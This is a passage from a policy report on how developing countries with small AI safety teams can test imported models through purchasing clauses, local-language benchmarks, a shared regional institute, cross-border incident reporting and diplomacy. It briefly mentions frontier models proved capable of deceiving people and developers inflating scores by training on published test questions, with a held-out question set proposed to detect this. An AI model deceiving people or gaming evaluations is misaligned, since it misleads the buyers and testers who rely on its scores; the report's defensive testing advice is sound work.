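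India and Brazil might get further by negotiating alone. According to Dias, they provide about 16% and 5.8% of ChatGPT's visitors, behind only the United States. But this gives their governments less leverage than it might seem, because most of those visitors are presumably private users who would stay even if the government switched to another provider.

A government may also fear retaliation. Dias reports that parts of the European Union's AI law, which binds companies based abroad, provoked threats of tariffs and other trade measures. Most developing economies have too little leverage to resist such pressure, particularly if they depend on foreign aid. A purchasing condition that requires suppliers to show their product works is a safer way to begin than a general law, because it covers only what the state buys and can treat local and foreign suppliers alike. A foreign government could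 still complain, so a ministry should check its trade agreements first.

The cost of testing is also an obstacle. A $22,000 test would add 22% to the cost of a $100,000 contract and about 2% to that of a $1 million one. The ministry could reserve the full clause for large contracts and for products that could injure someone. A short trial by staff would be enough for a small, low-risk purchase, such as a chatbot that answers questions about library opening hours.

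### Tests that need local authors

If a Kenyan team writes a good set of health questions in Swahili, ministries in Tanzania can use it. A developer in California, which can't easily produce such a set itself, can also use it before releasing a model. Orembo wants Kenya to contribute such benchmarks, and Segun and colleagues propose a collection covering at least 25 African languages. Sharma and Munga propose connecting language projects in Latin America, India and Africa so that they can agree on how to collect and license data.

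Adapting an existing test to a new country takes more than translation. Dias describes how Indian researchers adapted a well-known test that covered nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and disability, but not caste. Before running any experiments, they checked the question templates by hand, added or removed some, and had people judge whether the templates made sense in India. They then translated the templates by machine into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the results, and devised new ways to score the answers. In another Indian project, the civil society group Tattle Civic Tech brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and others, who produced about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

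The main needs are therefore native speakers, people who know the subject, and time. Data protection law can add to the cost. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use two expensive techniques to test AI within the region's rules. One leaves data on the devices where people stored them, and the other protects records with blockchain cryptography. Dias argues that removing names could have protected people equally well for much less money. A health ministry can avoid much of the problem by asking midwives to invent realistic cases instead of using patients' records.

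Developers could spoil the test by training their models on the published questions, which would raise the models' scores without making them any safer. Whoever writes the test can guard against this by publishing 500 questions and keeping another 500 of the same difficulty private. If a new model gets 96% on the public half and 88% on the private half, the difference is too large to be chance, and a buyer should trust the lower score. The country could also offer to run the private questions for a developer in return for early notice of its next release, although a developer with few customers in that language may not think the trade worthwhile.

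### A shared institute

If twelve neighbouring states had three testers each, every state could have a few people who understand language models but nobody who can test a model's hacking skills. If each sent one person to a shared laboratory, they would have a team of twelve that could cover both. A ministry would send in a product, and the laboratory would return a report that every member state could use.

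Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute in 2025. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region, advise governments and seek the computing power to evaluate frontier models. The proposal also includes an annual forum under the African Union, with a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would develop model rules and negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent. The African Union's strategy already calls for a yearly conference on AI safety and security.

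Orembo argued for much the same thing in July 2026, because setting up an advanced testing institute in every African country wouldn't be feasible. Orembo wants the institute to include civil society groups, which often hear about harm before officials do. Orembo also focuses more on imported systems, which seems the better starting point, since most of the AI that African hospitals and banks buy will depend on foreign models.

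Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI safety institute, and Orembo took up the idea a year later, but neither text names a host or sets out a budget. The African Union had already appointed experts to advise it on AI, peace and security when Segun and colleagues wrote, but it does not appear to have created the institute since. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing could be a practical partner because it already serves researchers across southern Africa.

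South-East Asia has moved further on shared tools. ASEAN's voluntary guide includes a risk-assessment template that companies in Malaysia, Indonesia or Viet Nam can fill in. Singapore, which is far richer per person, has led most of the testing. Dias lists a red-teaming challenge for Asia and the Pacific and a benchmark in several of the region's languages. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore paired 17 organisations that use AI with 16 testing specialists, some of them from other ASEAN countries. A separate group, AI Safety Asia, has trained Indonesian officials, including on frontier risks. This work gives the region's testers experience of working together, but it does not give a ministry in Jakarta a regional laboratory that must examine its products.

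A shared institute could weaken the governments it is meant to help. If it pays better, it may hire away a small ministry's only good engineer. An institute that answers to dozens of governments may also hesitate to publish a report that embarrasses one of them, and India's network in Africa shows how easily responsibilities can become unclear in a large partnership. Short placements would reduce the loss of staff, because engineers would return to their ministries after six months with new skills. To make the institute more willing to publish, four or five countries could start it under a written rule that its director decides what to publish, and others could join later.

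These states could afford the institute. If ten governments each paid $300,000, it would have $3 million. Brazil initially allocated about $7 million for this kind of work, according to Dias.

### Reports that cross borders

The same chatbot may serve clinics in six countries. If a fault appears in all six countries, an official in each may see too few cases to recognise it.

Suppose six countries each normally receive one report a month about the chatbot, and a faulty update doubles the rate to two. An official who sees two reports has little reason to worry, because chance alone would produce two or more in about one month out of four. If the countries combine their reports, the total rises from six to 12. Chance alone would produce 12 or more in only about one month out of 50, so someone should contact the supplier.

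To share reports of AI incidents, the countries need a common form, someone in each capital to read the reports, and an agreement on who may see them. Segun and colleagues propose that the African Union's forum publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps in governance. That could guide policy, but it would be too slow for a chatbot fault, which countries need to hear about the same day.

Privacy law makes some exchanges hard. Dias explains that an American act bars companies from giving personal communications to foreign authorities, even with the names removed, unless the two countries have a suitable agreement. Governments may also hold back reports that make their own hospitals look careless. Both problems shrink if the countries exchange only the product's name, the version, the fault and the remedy. A warning that "version 4.2 confuses two drug names in Hausa" contains no patient information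 and doesn't have to name a hospital.

States could share data on legal terms like those of LatAm-GPT, a language model project with more than 30 partner institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean. Sharma and Munga write that its partners typically keep control of their data and allow only defined uses, such as training and evaluating models. A Mexican health authority could share its incident reports with Brazil on similar terms and forbid their use in court or in advertising.

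Segun and colleagues also want an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, which would monitor social media, messaging and radio in many African languages. It could help journalists and peacebuilders respond before a false story leads to violence. But they also describe fears about facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda, and a Nigerian government request for access that would have let it delete posts on Twitter. Such a government could use a warning system to find its critics, so the operators should be independent of the police and should not read private messages. A register of failed AI products is much less open to this abuse, so governments should build it first.

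### Votes and summits

According to Dias, a 2024 survey by a United Nations advisory body found that seven countries took part in all seven of the main AI governance efforts outside the UN, while 118 took part in none. Most of the 118 were developing countries. Since then, governments have gained several new places to make requests, and the core countries have used different ones.

| Forum | Core countries known to have taken part | What they sought or obtained |
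|---|---|---|
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, South Africa | Rules that reduce risks and meet every country's needs; help with managing risk; independent audits |
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | India, as host | Voluntary promises from developers to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | South Africa | Frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries |
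| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Brazil, Indonesia, Viet Nam | Founding membership |

The table gives the participation that is clear from the sources, so a country's absence from a row doesn't mean that it stayed away.

BRICS, a group of 11 large developing and emerging economies, has produced the fullest statement of what several core countries want. Its leaders asked for AI governance that respects sovereignty and works within national rules and the UN Charter. The demand for sovereignty protects a country that wants to test an imported model for itself, but a government could also cite it to stop anyone from examining its own systems.

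India's summit produced little binding work on safety. Dias expected its effect on testing to be uncertain because the summit emphasised adopting AI. The developers' promises could still help a tester in Chennai learn which medical questions people ask most often in Tamil.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN General Assembly created it by resolution, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired it (United Nations, 2026). Orembo reports that most governments from the Global South argued about power and capacity, while scientists warned that frontier models had proved capable of deceiving people.

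The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas in which the chairs found agreement. These are that AI offers benefits if governments weigh them against the risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can govern AI; that human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout a system's life; and that no government or company can govern AI alone. These points will help a minister who wants money for training, but none deals with testing models or with emergencies, such as whom to call when an AI agent enters the power grid.

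The Dialogue is still the broadest forum of its kind. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call it a rare opportunity as chances for international cooperation shrink. Orembo wants African countries to invest in regional testing and get evidence from African researchers into the UN's scientific assessments before the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. That evidence would give their delegates something more specific to discuss than a general need for capacity.

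China's new World AI Cooperation Organization still has to build its secretariat, so it has more jobs to offer. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the organisation in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Brazil among the signatories, which also included ten African and 12 Asian countries. Viet Nam and seven other countries followed on 30 and 31 July, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency.

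The agreement's stated aim is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Forum Macao also lists joint research and more equal access to the technology as aims. China's ministry named only some of the signatories and reported no particular requests from any of them. In August the organisation had not settled its leadership or governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). On 6 November 2026, China became the first member to ratify the agreement. It promised to focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

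Members may reasonably worry that an organisation headquartered in Shanghai will mainly promote Chinese models, and a country would gain little by replacing its dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. But Brazil, Indonesia and Viet Nam have no seat in the international evaluation network, and as founders of the Shanghai organisation they can make requests while its rules are still open. They could ask for Chinese developers' test results in Portuguese, Indonesian and Vietnamese, or for a shared fund that pays testers whom the host government doesn't choose.

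Diplomacy also takes staff time. If a team of five sends two people to Geneva for a week, after two weeks of preparation, it loses six person-weeks of work and may gain only a paragraph in the meeting's summary. It would do better to write one short request and give it to the diplomats who are already going. A good request would be for every leading developer to have a contact who answers emergency calls from any government within an hour. Developers could agree to this without revealing a model or delaying a launch, and a small state can make the same request in New York, in Shanghai and at the next AI summit.

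### Where to start with five people

A team of five has too few people to test models in general, so it should choose one public decision and make that decision safer. If it starts in January 2027, its first year could go like this:

1. **January: open an address for reports of AI failures and collect emergency contacts.** One person can do this in a month. It comes first because reports take time to arrive, and the early ones will show the team where to look.
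2. **February: list the AI products that public bodies use or plan to buy.** The team can't set priorities without the list. A full national risk assessment can wait.
3. **March: put the clause into one important contract.** The team should do this before it builds a test, because the contract gives it access to the product and obliges the hospital to act on the result.
4. **April to August: test that product.** The engineer runs the test, and the team hires native speakers and clinicians by the day. One finished test that changes a purchase will do more to win next year's budget than five unfinished ones.
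5. **September onwards: exchange questions and fault reports with two neighbours.** By then the team has something to offer in return. Larger regional plans can grow from this.

The team has to have its request for New York ready by May, but preparing it will take only a day. The team should leave frontier tests to others and read their reports.

### Where to start with fifty

A team of fifty can do several jobs at once, but it should start them in much the same order, because test results are most useful when someone is already required to act on them. The staff numbers below are one reasonable way to divide the team.

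| Order | Work | Staff | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incident desk and emergency contacts | 8 | Enough people for someone to be on call every night |
| 2 | Purchasing terms and legal advice | 5 | Contracts oblige suppliers to hand over products and buyers to use the results |
| 3 | Tests of finished products | 14 | Hospitals, banks and welfare offices affect the most people soonest |
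| 4 | Local test questions | 10 | The product tests will show which languages and subjects need them |
| 5 | Open-weight models and hacking skills | 8 | The team can download these models, but first needs an isolated network |
| 6 | Regional and international work | 5 | Other countries will listen more closely to a team that has published tests |

The incident desk and the contracts could start within three months, the product tests within six, and the open-weight tests in the second year. A country of this size could also host a regional laboratory and lend two testers to a neighbour with a team of five. In return, the neighbour would supply test questions in languages that the host country's own people don't speak.

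The team's last step should be to ask developers for access to unreleased models. By then it will have published tests, developed some useful local questions to offer in exchange, and practised containing agents on its own network.
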